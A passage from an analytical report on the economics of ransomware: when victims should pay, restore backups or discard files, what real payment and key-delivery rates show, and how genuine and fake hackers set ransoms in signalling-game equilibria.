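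### Restoring from a backup

In the second version of the game, the victim can also recover from a backup. The preprint's payoff for failed cracking is missing the same term in this version.

A simplified calculation shows how a backup changes the decision. Suppose that restoring from the backup costs k and succeeds with probability s, and that the victim does not pay if it fails. The expected loss from restoring is k + (1 − s)x, compared with r + (1 − p)x from paying. For very valuable files, k and r hardly matter, so the victim should restore if the backup is more reliable than the hacker (s > p) and pay if it is less reliable (s < p).

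If the backup is certain to work, paying is better only when the ransom is cheaper than the restoration and x is less than (k − r)/(1 − p). With k = 1.5, r = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this limit is 10. The victim should discard files worth less than 0.56, pay for files worth between 0.56 and 10, and restore more valuable ones. The preprint's formulas gave the same pattern for cracking. The pattern is correct for a sound backup because the backup removes the risk of losing the files, but a cracking attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success leaves most of that risk in place.

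Data on real attacks suggest that a backup has to be very good to affect whether victims pay. Meurs and colleagues found that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay than victims with none. Allowing for other differences between victims, they found that those whose backups were unusable or only partly usable paid about as readily as those without any. The earlier *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, gives reasons why a backup may not help: attackers look for backups and delete them, restoring can cost more than the ransom, and many companies don't know how long restoring will take.

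Restoring the files also doesn't remove the intruder. In two of the cases that Meurs and colleagues studied, victims restored their backups without fully cleaning their systems and were infected with ransomware again within days. Both still recovered from their backups, but their outages lasted longer.

### How often victims pay

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* uses Dutch data on 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023. Meurs and colleagues compiled the data from reports to the Dutch police and the files of a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Of the victims, 119 (24.7%) paid the ransom.

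Other sources give quite different payment rates. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey, puts the rate at 48%. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that only 19% of the victims the company advised in the second quarter of 2026 paid, the lowest rate it has recorded. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the rate for 2025 at 28.8%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

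The rates differ partly because the sources count different victims. The 48% covers the 1,214 surveyed organisations whose data the attackers encrypted. Coveware's 19% also includes victims whose data the attackers only stole, 15% of whom paid.

Coveware by Veeam reports that the average annual payment rate in its own cases fell from 77.25% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

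A lower payment rate does not show that victims trust hackers less, because the rate depends on more than p. If victims can only pay or discard, the rate is the share of them for whom x exceeds r/p. Suppose file values are spread evenly between zero and four times the ransom. If every victim is sure the hacker is genuine, 75% pay. The rate falls to 25% if p drops to 1/3, or if p stays at 1 and two-thirds of victims acquire a sound backup. Backups probably explain part of the real decline. Sophos found that 66% of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier.

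Ransom demands are similarly hard to interpret. Meurs and colleagues found that victims were more likely to pay after a high opening demand and a large discount than when the attacker set a low, fixed price. This result, the pricing paradox of their title, contrasts with the r/p rule, under which a higher ransom should mean fewer payments.

Their explanation is that the two groups of victims differ. Attackers use fixed prices in cheap, automated attacks on victims from whom they expect little. They bargain with victims who look able to pay a large sum, only some of whom stay in the negotiation until the end. Following the r/p rule, someone with files worth €5,000 will refuse a demand for €6,000, while a manufacturer with files worth €5 million will consider €500,000 after an opening demand of €1 million.

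A more direct comparison supports the rule. Meurs and colleagues also analysed 237 transcripts of negotiations with 23 ransomware groups. Among negotiations with a similar number of messages, victims paid less often when the opening demand was larger. However, the transcripts come only from groups whose negotiations became public, and the comparison cannot show that larger demands caused victims to refuse.

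The transcripts also show that the first demand is often not the price the victim pays. In the Sophos survey, 51% of organisations that paid a ransom paid less than the original demand. In the ransomware game, the hacker names one sum and the victim responds to it, so in practice the r in r/p should be the final offer.

### How often paying brings the files back

To estimate p, it helps to know what happened to victims who paid. Few studies record this, and the best figures come from Meurs and colleagues, who reviewed the 119 Dutch cases individually.

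| What happened after payment | Victims | Share of payers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No key arrived | 3 | 2.5% |
| The key was late, partial or at first unusable | 8 | 6.7% |
| The attacker demanded more money | 9 | 7.6% |

In the three cases without a key, the attacker broke off contact as soon as the money arrived, exactly as a fake hacker in the game would. The other cases are harder to classify. One service company paid €300,000, waited two more days for a working key, and was out of action for nine days in all. A manufacturer that paid €22,000 received one key out of three, and got the other two by telling the attackers what failing to deliver would do to their reputation. (Meurs and colleagues altered the sums slightly to protect the victims' identities.)

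Some of the new demands were modest. One victim paid €6,000 and then another €4,500, which unlocked everything. In the game's terms, the hacker was genuine but the ransom was really €10,500. Another victim paid €10,000 and was then told that this covered only one server and that the rest would cost about €1.3 million. That organisation had no backups, but it refused to pay more and spent €2.5 million to €3.5 million on recovery.

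The estimate of p depends on which of these cases count as failures. If only the three missing keys do, 97.5% of payers dealt with a genuine hacker. If every case in the table does, and no victim appears in it twice, the figure is 83%. The corresponding thresholds are 1.03r and 1.20r, so for most victims the definition of failure would not change the decision whether to pay.

There are more serious doubts about the figure. It rests on only three missing keys, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. Meurs and colleagues also treat their counts of failures as minimums, because case files often end before the incident does. Many victims never report the attack to the police. According to Meurs and colleagues, 34 of the 55 Dutch victims in the response company's files had done so, and in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* they cite a later estimate that around 40% of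 attacks are reported.

Selection is the largest problem, because victims are more likely to pay hackers whom they expect to keep their word. Suppose 60% of hackers are genuine, and victims can sometimes recognise a gang with a bad record, so they pay 40% of the genuine hackers and 5% of the fake ones. Then 26% of victims pay, close to the Dutch rate, and 92% of payers get their files back. A victim who knows nothing about the attacker should use p = 0.6 and a threshold of 1.67r, but estimating p from the payers' experience would give 0.92 and a threshold of 1.08r.

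The Sophos survey is much larger but cannot be used to estimate p. Respondents reported how they got their data back, and the 48% who chose "paid ransom and got data back" had all recovered something. Organisations that paid, received nothing and then restored a backup would not fit that answer, so their number is unknown. Respondents could also choose more than one answer. Since 66% used backups and 2% recovered nothing, at least 16% chose both backups and payment, and it is unclear which of the two brought their data back.

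A victim who knows which gang is responsible can look at that gang's record, but the record isn't always a reliable guide either. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a January 2020 case involving Dharma, a ransomware strain known at the time for fairly predictable results. The attackers vanished a week or two into the negotiation, then returned weeks later and said that a virus had made the whole team ill and that they could no longer deliver anything. Coveware first took this for an excuse, but later concluded that the attackers had quite likely caught COVID-19.

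The Dharma case shows that a hacker can be willing to return the files but unable to. A practical estimate of p therefore has to multiply the probability that a hacker is willing by the probability that a willing hacker is able. If 95% of hackers are willing and 95% of those are able, p is about 0.90. A victim can get evidence of ability by asking the hacker to decrypt a few sample files, which some gangs offer to do, but this doesn't show whether the hacker will hand over the key after payment.

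Many attackers have no track record that a victim can check. Coveware by Veeam reports that one-person and very small operations accounted for 17% of cases in the second quarter of 2026, and notes that such attackers may be improvising or promising things they cannot deliver.

Coveware by Veeam also warns executives against deciding by averages, which is what the r/p rule does. For example, a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost more than 100 might have files worth 90 and face a demand for 20. At p = 0.9, the files are worth far more than the threshold of about 22, so under the rule the firm should pay. But its owners might reasonably refuse, because paying carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 110 and going bankrupt, whereas the firm is certain to survive if it gives up the files and loses 90.

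### Stolen data, the law and later victims

The game covers only the return of encrypted files. Many attackers now copy the data and threaten to publish it, either in addition to encrypting it or instead. Coveware by Veeam found that attackers had taken data in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026.

The r/p rule extends to such cases. Let L be the harm that publication would do, and let σ be the probability that paying prevents a publication that would otherwise happen. The victim should pay if px + σL > r. If the attackers only stole data, x is zero and the condition becomes L > r/σ, which is the r/p rule with L in place of x and σ in place of p.

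However, σ is much harder to estimate than p. A victim can test a key within minutes, but nobody can prove that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware notes that many professional advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial interest in keeping its promises. Fang and colleagues' two types, genuine and fake, don't allow for a hacker who gives victims working keys but keeps their data.

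Victims who pay a hacker for silence can also be exposed even when the hacker wants to keep the bargain. In 2026, someone leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which extorts law firms. Coveware reports that the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

Paying a gang that is under sanctions may be illegal, which can rule out payment or add an expected penalty to r. A victim who doesn't know who the hacker is cannot exclude this possibility. Paying also rarely frees a company from its duty to notify regulators and customers, according to Coveware, so the victim should not count avoided notification costs as a benefit of paying.

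The rule also doesn't account for people other than the victim and the hacker, even though a ransom helps to finance attacks on them. If each payment causes an expected harm e to later victims, paying is worthwhile for society as a whole only when x exceeds (r + e)/p. When x is between r/p and (r + e)/p, the victim gains by paying, but later victims are expected to lose more than the victim gains.

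Governments have considered several ways to close this gap. Meurs and colleagues mention a British proposal to ban operators of critical national infrastructure from paying, but argue against bans because they would harm unprepared victims. In the earlier example, a victim with files worth 100 expects to lose 10.5 by paying, but would lose all 100 under a ban if they had no other way to recover the files. Meurs and colleagues prefer a tax or a cap on ransoms. A tax at rate τ raises the threshold to (1 + τ)r/p, which deters the victims who gain least from paying but still lets those who would otherwise be ruined pay. A cap would give victims a credible reason to refuse to pay more than the capped amount.

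Hackers' reliability also affects later victims. Meurs and colleagues found that attackers mostly deliver what they promise, probably to protect their reputations. The researchers doubt whether such an orderly criminal market is good for society. Returning files helps the victim who paid, but it also raises p for the next victim, who then has more reason to pay.

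## What each type of hacker demands, and who gains from the victim's doubt

A higher p also lets hackers charge more. A hacker who knows that victims follow the r/p rule can work out how many will pay each possible ransom and demand the one that brings in the most. The two types demand different sums because a victim who pays is worth more to the fake hacker than to the genuine one.

### What each ransom brings in

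In the game of Fang and colleagues, the hacker knows how file values are distributed among victims, and can therefore predict two things about any ransom r:

- S(r), the share of victims who end up paying, whether at once or after failing to crack the files.
- T(r), the share who leave the hacker in control until the later eviction date. This group consists of everyone who pays at once and everyone who tries to crack the files and fails.

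The expected income from an attack, before its cost, is then

Genuine hacker: rS(r)

Fake hacker: b1 + ΔT(r) + rS(r)

Each type demands the ransom that maximises its income, and attacks only if that income exceeds the cost of the attack. The two ransoms and the victim's thresholds form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Fang and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists as long as r × p2, the average sum collected after a failed attempt at cracking, does not grow without limit as the ransom rises.

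Fang and colleagues find that, at any given ransom, the fake hacker earns more than the genuine one. The difference is b1 + ΔT(r), which follows directly from the two formulas. This holds however victims decide, so the loss term missing from the preprint's cracking payoff does not affect it, but both types must face the same victims and the same attack cost. They infer that fake attacks may be more common than people expect.

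### The solution when victims can only pay or discard

The equilibrium is easy to find by hand if cracking is ruled out. Suppose file values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most victims have files of modest value and a few have very valuable ones. The share of victims whose files are worth more than x is then e^(−x). Victims pay when x exceeds r/p, so the share who pay is e^(−r/p), and S and T are the same.

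Consider a hacker who raises the ransom by a small amount ε. Everyone who still pays hands over ε more, but a fraction ε/p of the payers drop out. The genuine hacker loses r with each of them, so the gain and the loss balance when r = p. The fake hacker loses r and also Δ, because a victim who gives up on the files cleans the machine sooner. The balance is then at r + Δ = p, and the fake hacker demands

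r = p − Δ.

With p = 0.9, b1 = 1 and b2 = 1.5, the two types compare as follows:

| | Genuine hacker | Fake hacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ransom | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Victims pay if their files are worth more than | 1 | 0.44 |
| Share of victims who pay | 37% | 64% |
| Ransom income per victim | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Income from control per victim | 0 | 1.32 |
| Total before the attack cost | 0.33 | 1.58 |

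The hacker who returns nothing thus gets paid far more often, simply by being cheaper. Fang and colleagues see the same pattern in their own examples. (The calculation assumes that victims keep p at 0.9 whatever sum the hacker demands.)

The size of the discount depends on how file values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 2, which also gives a mean of 1, the ransoms are 0.9 and 0.65, so the fake hacker's discount is only half of Δ.

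If the mean file value is m, the exponential version gives ransoms of pm for the genuine hacker and pm − Δ for one who gains from longer control. Suppose p is 0.9, files are worth €1,000 on average, and a miner earning €0.10 a day gains an extra week if the victim pays. Then Δ is €0.70, so the genuine hacker demands €900 and the miner €899.30. The gap is noticeable only when longer control is worth an amount comparable to the value of the victim's files, as it could be for a thief waiting for the login to a company's bank account.

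### Adding the option to crack

Fang and colleagues use the same distribution and values of p, b1 and b2 in their first numerical example. Their victims can also try to crack the files at a cost of 1. If cracking fails, they pay with probability 1/(1 + r)², at an extra cost of 0.5. The example doesn't give a value for p1, the chance that cracking succeeds. With p1 = 0.1, the value in their later examples, their formulas give ransoms of about 0.86 and 0.40.

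The genuine hacker asks for slightly less than 0.9 here to keep the owners of the most valuable files from trying to crack them. Once the missing loss term is restored, no victim would try cracking at either ransom, and the demands are exactly 0.9 and 0.4. The attack costs 0.2 in this example, which leaves the genuine hacker with 0.13 and the fake one with 1.38.

### Who gains from the doubt

Comparing the example with a world in which everyone can tell the two types apart shows what the victim's doubt is worth to each side.

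Victims would never pay a hacker they knew was fake, so that hacker would earn only b1 = 1. When victims are in doubt, the fake hacker earns an extra 0.58, of which 0.26 is ransom and 0.32 comes from holding paying victims' machines for longer. A hacker known to be genuine would demand 1, and 37% of victims would pay, for an income of 0.37. When victims are in doubt, the same share pays, but the genuine hacker demands only 0.9 to compensate them for the risk of dealing with a fake, and so earns 0.33.

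The fake hacker's extra income depends entirely on the record of genuine hackers. This is why both types earn more when genuine hackers are more common, as Fang and colleagues also found. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the ransoms drop to 0.6 and 0.1, and the incomes to 0.22 and 1.51. This finding, unlike the fake type's lead, depends on the victim's thresholds, because p affects hackers only through victims' decisions. It still holds with the loss term restored. A higher p favours paying over both other options, and cracking over discarding, so more victims pay any given ransom.

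Victims lose slightly less on average when they don't know which type of hacker they face. Their average loss, counting both lost files and ransoms, is 0.661, compared with 0.669 when the types are known. The genuine hackers' discount saves victims 0.033 on average, while payments to fake hackers cost them 0.026.

That small advantage is fragile. If longer control adds 0.5 to the loss of each victim who pays a fake hacker, which the game would not count, the average loss under doubt rises to 0.69. A single victim who could privately tell the types apart, while hackers kept demanding 0.9 and 0.4, would expect to lose only 0.634. Information about types helps victims most when hackers do not know that victims have it, because hackers then have no reason to change their demands.

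### Does the fake hacker always ask for less?

Fang and colleagues show in Theorem 3.6 that the genuine hacker demands at least as much as the fake hacker if the fake hacker's ransom is small enough that some victims pay straight away, and at most as much if it is so large that nobody does.

The theorem assumes that r × p2(r) decreases as r rises, but no useful p2 can meet this condition. Since p2 is a probability, the product is close to zero when the ransom is close to zero, and it can never be negative. It would therefore have to be zero for every ransom, which means victims would never pay after a failed attempt. The part about large ransoms would then be empty, because nobody would pay one. The function in the paper's example also breaks the condition, because r/(1 + r)² rises until r reaches 1, and both equilibrium ransoms are below 1.

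A simpler argument justifies the ranking for small ransoms without the assumption. By definition, the genuine hacker's ransom maximizes ransom income alone. The fake hacker would choose a different ransom only to gain more control, so the fake hacker's ransom must leave at least as many machines under the hacker's control. If T(r) falls as the ransom rises, the fake hacker's ransom must be the lower one.

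When victims can only pay or discard, T(r) falls as the ransom r rises, whatever the distribution of file values. When victims can also try cracking, T(r) never rises with the ransom, provided that those who fail to crack the files pay only if paying is worthwhile. A higher ransom moves some victims from paying to cracking or discarding, and some from cracking to discarding, and each move shortens the hacker's stay. The opposite ranking arises only if victims misjudge cracking, as they do under the preprint's payoff.

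### What backups do to hackers' income

Suppose that 40% of victims have a free and perfectly reliable backup, and the rest are as before. Neither type of hacker changes its ransom, because the victims who might pay have the same range of file values. The genuine hacker's income falls from 0.33 to just under 0.2, which no longer covers the attack cost of 0.2. In this model, genuine hackers, who return files, therefore give up, while fake hackers, who don't, still earn 1.35 and continue.

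Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, reach a similar conclusion about hackers who copy a victim's files and sell them. Backups and a policy of never paying can reduce an ordinary extortionist's income to zero, but these hackers can still sell the data.

Fang and colleagues claim that backups that are costly to restore can increase the income of both types of hacker and so encourage attacks. They first show that, when ransoms are not too large, backups reduce hackers' income if the cost of restoring is at most the cost of cracking multiplied by the chance that the backup works. They then give an example that breaks this condition, in which cracking costs 0.3, restoring costs 0.6, each succeeds 30% of the time, and both types earn more when victims have backups.

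The result comes from how the second game is set up. A victim with a backup has to try restoring first and can try cracking only if that fails. The list of actions includes cracking straight away, but the analysis drops that option. Acquiring a backup therefore replaces a cheap first step with an expensive one, which makes paying look better. Real victims can choose not to use a bad backup. If we also add back the missing loss term, backups make no difference to either type's income in this example, because victims pay or discard.

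A poor backup can still help a fake hacker. A victim who would otherwise have discarded the files and cleaned the machine may spend a week trying to restore a corrupted backup while the intruder stays connected, so the fake hacker earns b2 instead of b1. A genuine hacker gains nothing from the delay, since a victim who did not think the files were worth the ransom at the start has no better reason to pay it a week later.

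### Why announce the attack at all?

Under the formula p − Δ, the ransom falls as the hacker's gain from staying rises, and if the gain is large enough, no ransom is left. The table shows this for p = 0.9.

| Δ | Ransom | Share who pay | Ransom income per victim | Total income above b1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 37% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 49% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 64% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
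| 0.75 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

When Δ reaches p, the hacker's best demand is zero, because the note's only purpose is to keep victims waiting for a key, and any price would make some of them give up and clean their machines. If Δ is larger, the hacker would pay victims to wait. Such a hacker should also be very easy to bargain with. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models negotiations in which only the attacker knows the lowest ransom they will accept, and for a fake hacker that minimum could be close to zero.

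A hacker who values control this much would do better to send no ransom note. The game excludes this option because every attack in it ends with a ransom demand. Suppose control of a machine earns a third of a unit per day, so b1 = 1 corresponds to eviction after three days and b2 = 1.5 to eviction after four and a half. Announcing the attack earns 1.58 units on average. Staying silent earns more than that by the fifth day, and intruders in the breach records that Farhang and Grossklags collected went unnoticed for 198 days on average.

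A hacker with a steady income should announce the attack only when that income is about to end, perhaps because the owner has started to investigate. A thief whose income has levelled off also loses little by sending a ransom note, since there is little left to steal. But for that thief Δ is close to zero, and the best ransom is close to p, the same as the genuine hacker's. The hackers who would offer the largest discount are therefore the least likely to ask for a ransom.

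### Is the type fixed or chosen?

Fang and colleagues take the hacker's type as given. But in the example, the fake hacker earns about 1.25 more per attack than the genuine one. A genuine hacker could try to earn the difference by keeping the key and installing a miner, so Fang and colleagues need a reason for genuine hackers to exist.

One possible reason is that faking adds to the cost of an attack, since running mining software or selling passwords takes skill and contacts. If it adds 1.25, hackers are indifferent between the two types when p is 0.9. This balance is unstable. If enough hackers switch to faking that p falls to 0.6, the fake hacker's advantage grows to 1.29, because the loss of trust hurts the genuine type more, so more hackers switch. Only differences among hackers could stop this, such as faking costing some of them much more than others.

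Another possible reason is reputation. Li and Liao begin with a hacker who attacks only once and has no reputation to protect. Returning files takes some effort, so this hacker never does it, even if the victim pays. The hacker also sells the stolen data whenever it fetches more than the sale costs. Victims foresee this and refuse to pay. A hacker motivated only by money therefore behaves like the fake type in a single attack, and the genuine type makes sense only if future victims will learn how this one was treated.

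Li and Liao then let victims judge a hacker by past conduct. A victim pays if the ransom is no more than the value of the files times the hacker's rate of returning them, plus the harm from a leak times the rate of keeping data private. In a simulation, 30 victims face a ransom of 50, with file values and leak harms drawn at random between 0 and 100. The hacker returns files to half of those who pay and must decide how often to sell their data.

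| Chance of selling a payer's data | Victims who pay | Profit from ransoms | Profit from data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21 | 997.5 | 47 | 1,044.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 950 | 274 | 1,224 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 807.5 | 542.2 | 1,349.7 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 522.5 | 802.4 | 1,324.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,018 | 1,018 |

The hacker earns most by betraying about 40% of the victims who pay, and so is neither always genuine nor always fake. In the ransomware game, p could therefore represent either one hacker's habits or a mixture of genuine and fake hackers. The victim's r/p rule would be the same in both cases.

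The exact figure of 40% deserves little weight, because it comes from one random draw of 30 victims and the totals barely change between 30% and 60%. The simulation also assumes that stolen data sells for as much as the leak costs the victim, which is a high estimate of the thief's revenue. When Li and Liao halve the market value of the data, the hacker generally does best by not selling the data of victims who pay.

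*The Impact of Cryptocurrency on Cybersecurity* (August, Dao and colleagues, 2025) models attackers of differing skill who can stay out, attack conventionally, or use ransomware, which costs more to set up. In equilibrium, the most skilled attackers use ransomware, the less skilled attack conventionally, and the least skilled stay out. The model has no fake hackers, because paying always reduces the victim's loss.

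The attackers have a second source of income, but it affects the ransom in the opposite way to Δ. They earn a fixed amount from each ransomware victim who refuses to pay, the same as from a conventional attack, and they give this up when a victim pays. No attacker would accept a ransom below that amount, so it sets a minimum. In the pay-or-discard example, an income of ρ from each victim who refuses raises the best ransom from p to p + ρ. A second income therefore lowers the ransom if the hacker collects it from victims who pay, as a miner does while they wait for a key, and raises it if the hacker collects it from victims who refuse, as a thief does by selling their data.

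The mixture of attackers in this model also responds to policy, sometimes perversely. Without ransomware, higher attack costs always mean fewer attackers. With it, August and colleagues find an intermediate range in which higher costs lead to more:

1. The higher cost drives some attackers out, and the lower risk persuades more users to leave their software unpatched.
2. Some of these users have a lot to lose and would pay a large ransom, so attackers raise their demands and switch from conventional attacks to ransomware.
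3. Victims of ransomware can limit their losses by paying, so even more users decide not to patch.
4. The growing number of unprotected machines attracts new attackers.

This is a theoretical possibility, and August and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how often it happens. But it means a defender cannot assume that the share of each type will stay the same after a policy change.

The type of system a defender runs also affects which hackers examine it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, study hackers who search for flaws in open systems, which are free to examine, and closed systems, which are not. "Good" hackers report a flaw and "bad" ones exploit it, so the genuine ransomware hacker would count as bad. Bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to bear the cost of examining a closed system. In the simplest version,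 with two hackers and two systems, a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in the closed system than in the open one if the bad hacker's reward is at least twice the cost of looking. With many hackers, and with very large rewards more common among the bad ones, every closed system is more likely than any open one to be exploited by a bad hacker.

Park and Park also examine whether it matters if hackers choose their type. In another version of the model, each hacker finds a flaw and then either reports or exploits it, whichever brings the larger private reward. Under a condition on how the rewards are distributed, this version reduces to the one with fixed types, with every hacker who would choose to report labelled "good". This works because neither reward depends on how many other hackers choose to exploit.

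The ransomware game lacks that property. The reward for faking depends on p, and p depends on how many hackers fake. This makes no difference to a victim deciding about one attack, because p is already fixed. But a government that wants to predict the effect of a ban, a tax or a backup campaign also has to work out how the policy would change p.

The effect of entry costs does carry over to ransomware. If a firm's security raises the cost of an attack from 0.2 to 0.4, the genuine hacker, who earns 0.33, stays away, while the fake one, who earns 1.58, still attacks. A firm that is hard to break into should therefore expect a larger share of fake hackers among those who succeed, and use a lower p than the general record of payments suggests. This does not apply if the firm's files are also worth more. With a mean value of 10 instead of 1, the genuine hacker earns 3.3, well above the cost of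 the attack.

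## Whether the ransom demand reveals the hacker's type

In the simplified ransomware game, the genuine hacker demands 0.9 and the fake one demands 0.4, so a victim who understood how hackers choose their demands could tell the two apart by the amount. Yet Fang and colleagues have the victim keep the same belief p whatever the hacker demands. They argue that victims cannot identify the type because the two sides meet only once, the victim does not know what the attack cost or what a fake hacker earns from control, and neither type always demands more than the other.

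### Three reasons for ignoring the demand

A victim who meets a hacker only once can't look back at how that hacker behaved before, but one observation can be enough to infer the hacker's type, as it was for the firm in the wiping game that noticed an upload. The victim only needs some idea of how often each type makes a given demand, which earlier victims can supply. The reports on ransomware families that Fang and colleagues would use to estimate p could also record how much the hackers who kept the files had demanded.

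Of the hidden costs and earnings, only Δ, the gain from longer control, changes the fake hacker's demand. The attack cost and b1 determine whether a hacker attacks but don't affect the ransom. Even without knowing the size of Δ, a victim knows that it lowers the demand, so any demand below 0.9 points to a fake hacker.

This inference gets weaker if hackers misjudge what files are worth. Suppose genuine demands range evenly from 0.6 to 1.2 and fake ones from 0.1 to 0.7. Only a fake hacker would demand 0.5, but either type is equally likely to demand 0.65, so after that demand the victim's belief stays at 0.9. If Δ is tiny, the victim can't learn the hacker's type from the demand, because a miner might demand €899.30 and a genuine hacker €900, for example.

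The third reason is the weakest, because a victim only needs to know what each type demands in this version of the game, not a ranking that holds in every version. Also, the fake hacker asks for more only if victims misjudge cracking.

The supposed equilibrium also has a formal problem, because it requires victims to ignore what they can infer from the demand. Victims see the demand before acting, and both demands occur in the equilibrium, so Bayes' rule applies to each. After a demand of 0.4 it gives a belief of zero, which makes paying a mistake however valuable the files are. Some real victims probably do ignore this information, since they are in a hurry and have never seen another ransom note.

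### When victims learn from the demand

Fang and colleagues do not work out what happens if victims update their beliefs. The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of D1 extend the simplified game and do not come from their preprint.

Let μ be the probability the victim assigns, after seeing the demand, to the hacker being genuine. Victims now pay if their files are worth more than r/μ, so the share who pay is e^(−r/μ).

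| Demand | Belief μ | Share who pay | Fake hacker's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4, and victims do not update | 0.9 | 64% | 1.58 |
| 0.4, and victims recognise it | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.9, and victims know that both types ask for it | 0.9 | 37% | 1.52 |

A fake hacker who expects victims to recognise the lower demand as a sign of a fake does better to copy the higher one. Suppose some victims draw the right conclusion from each demand, while the rest keep their belief at 0.9. Once about one victim in ten draws that conclusion, the fake hacker earns more by demanding 0.9 than by demanding 0.4.

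In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently and so reveal themselves. No such equilibrium exists here if both types attack. If one did, nobody would pay the fake hacker, who would earn only b1 = 1, while some victims would have to pay the genuine hacker for the attack to cover its cost. But the fake hacker could then copy the genuine demand, collect the same ransom from the same victims, and also keep their machines for longer. A hacker known to be genuine does best by demanding 1, and the fake hacker could earn 1.55 by copying that demand.

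The alternative is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types make the same demand and victims can't tell them apart. If both demand 0.9, 37% of victims pay. The genuine hacker still earns 0.33, but fake hackers now collect 0.33 per victim in ransom instead of 0.26, which raises victims' average loss from 0.661 to 0.669. Fake hackers stop offering a discount because victims can correctly infer what it means, so this ability leaves victims slightly worse off as a group.

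### Beliefs about unexpected demands

Both types could also pool at many sums other than 0.9. Which of these are equilibria depends on what victims would think of a demand that no hacker is supposed to make. Bayes' rule doesn't apply to such a demand, and *Deception by Design* (2015), which applies signalling games to network defence, follows the usual convention of allowing any belief. (In a signalling game, a player with a private type moves first, and the other player sees the move and responds.)

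If both types demand the same sum and victims take any other demand as a sign of a fake hacker, nobody would pay a different sum, so neither type has a reason to demand one. The genuine hacker must still earn more than the attack cost of 0.2, which is possible with any shared demand between about 0.27 and 2.13. At the lower end of that range 74% of victims pay, compared with 9% at the upper end.

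Such pessimistic beliefs can be hard to defend. Suppose both types normally demand 0.9 and one hacker demands 1.2. Even if every victim took the higher demand as proof of honesty, only 30% would pay, and a fake hacker would earn 1.512, slightly less than the 1.515 from demanding 0.9. A genuine hacker would earn 0.36 instead of 0.33. Only a genuine hacker could gain from demanding 1.2, so a victim who works this out should trust the demand. This test, which game theorists call the intuitive criterion, rules out any type that could not gain from the unexpected move, however the other side responded. Pooling at 0.9 fails it because a genuine hacker would switch to 1.2.

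### The D1 criterion

Banks and Sobel proposed a stricter test in 1987, the D1 criterion, which can rule out a type even if that type might gain from the unexpected move. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that D1 is based on which type is most likely to benefit. If a first type would strictly gain under every response that left a second at least as well off as before, the observer should disregard the second type.

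*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) applies the test by comparing how favourable the response has to be before each type gains. In the ransom game, this threshold is the share of victims who must pay. Suppose both types normally demand 0.9 and one considers demanding 1.

| | Genuine hacker | Fake hacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from demanding 0.9, above b1 for the fake hacker | 0.331 | 0.515 |
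| Gain from each victim who pays 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share who must pay for 1 to be better | 33.1% | 34.3% |

The genuine hacker has the lower threshold, so D1 attributes the demand of 1, and every other increase that could benefit the genuine hacker, to the genuine type. A higher demand drives some payers away, and the fake hacker loses Δ as well as the ransom for each of them, so the fake hacker is less willing to take the risk. For demands below 0.9, the fake hacker has the lower threshold, and D1 attributes them to the fake type.

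A genuine hacker can undermine pooling at any sum by asking for slightly more than the usual demand, which gains the victims' full trust and leads more of them to pay. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a game where a defender sends the signal. There, the D1 criterion attributes a higher signal to the high type, which breaks pooling at any positive signal.

If hackers can name any sum, the only outcome that passes D1 is one in which victims pay nobody, genuine hackers stop attacking, and fake hackers earn only b1. D1 does not help genuine hackers return, because under D1 victims attribute any new demand to a fake hacker. A fake hacker would gain from even the smallest chance of payment, while a genuine one would first have to recover the cost of the attack.

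A legal cap on ransoms would change this result. With a cap of 1, both types could demand exactly 1, and a genuine hacker could not stand out by asking for more. A cap could therefore help fake hackers hide, even if it has advantages for victims.

The D1 criterion is a poor guide to what victims will believe. In the example, it attributes a demand of 1 entirely to the genuine type because of a gap of 1.2 percentage points between two thresholds that no victim could calculate. If victims did trust that demand, the trust would not last, because a fake hacker could copy the demand and earn 1.55 instead of 1.52. D1 shows that pooling at 0.9 is fragile, but it does not show that a high demand is a sign of honesty.

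### Proof that data was stolen

Any hacker can demand any amount, so a demand is easy to copy, but evidence may be harder to fake. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models attackers who threaten to publish a victim's data. An attacker's type depends on whether they really copied any data, which victims often cannot establish because the logs are missing. In about half of the 452 attacks in the study's Dutch data, it remained unknown whether data had been copied.

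The victim starts with a probability α that the attacker has the data. Paying saves the victim a recovery cost V and, if the data was stolen, reputational damage T. Paying also brings legal and other costs L. The highest ransom the victim will pay therefore depends on what they believe:

| Belief | Highest ransom | For α = 0.6, V = 20, T = L = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker has the data | V + T − L | 20 |
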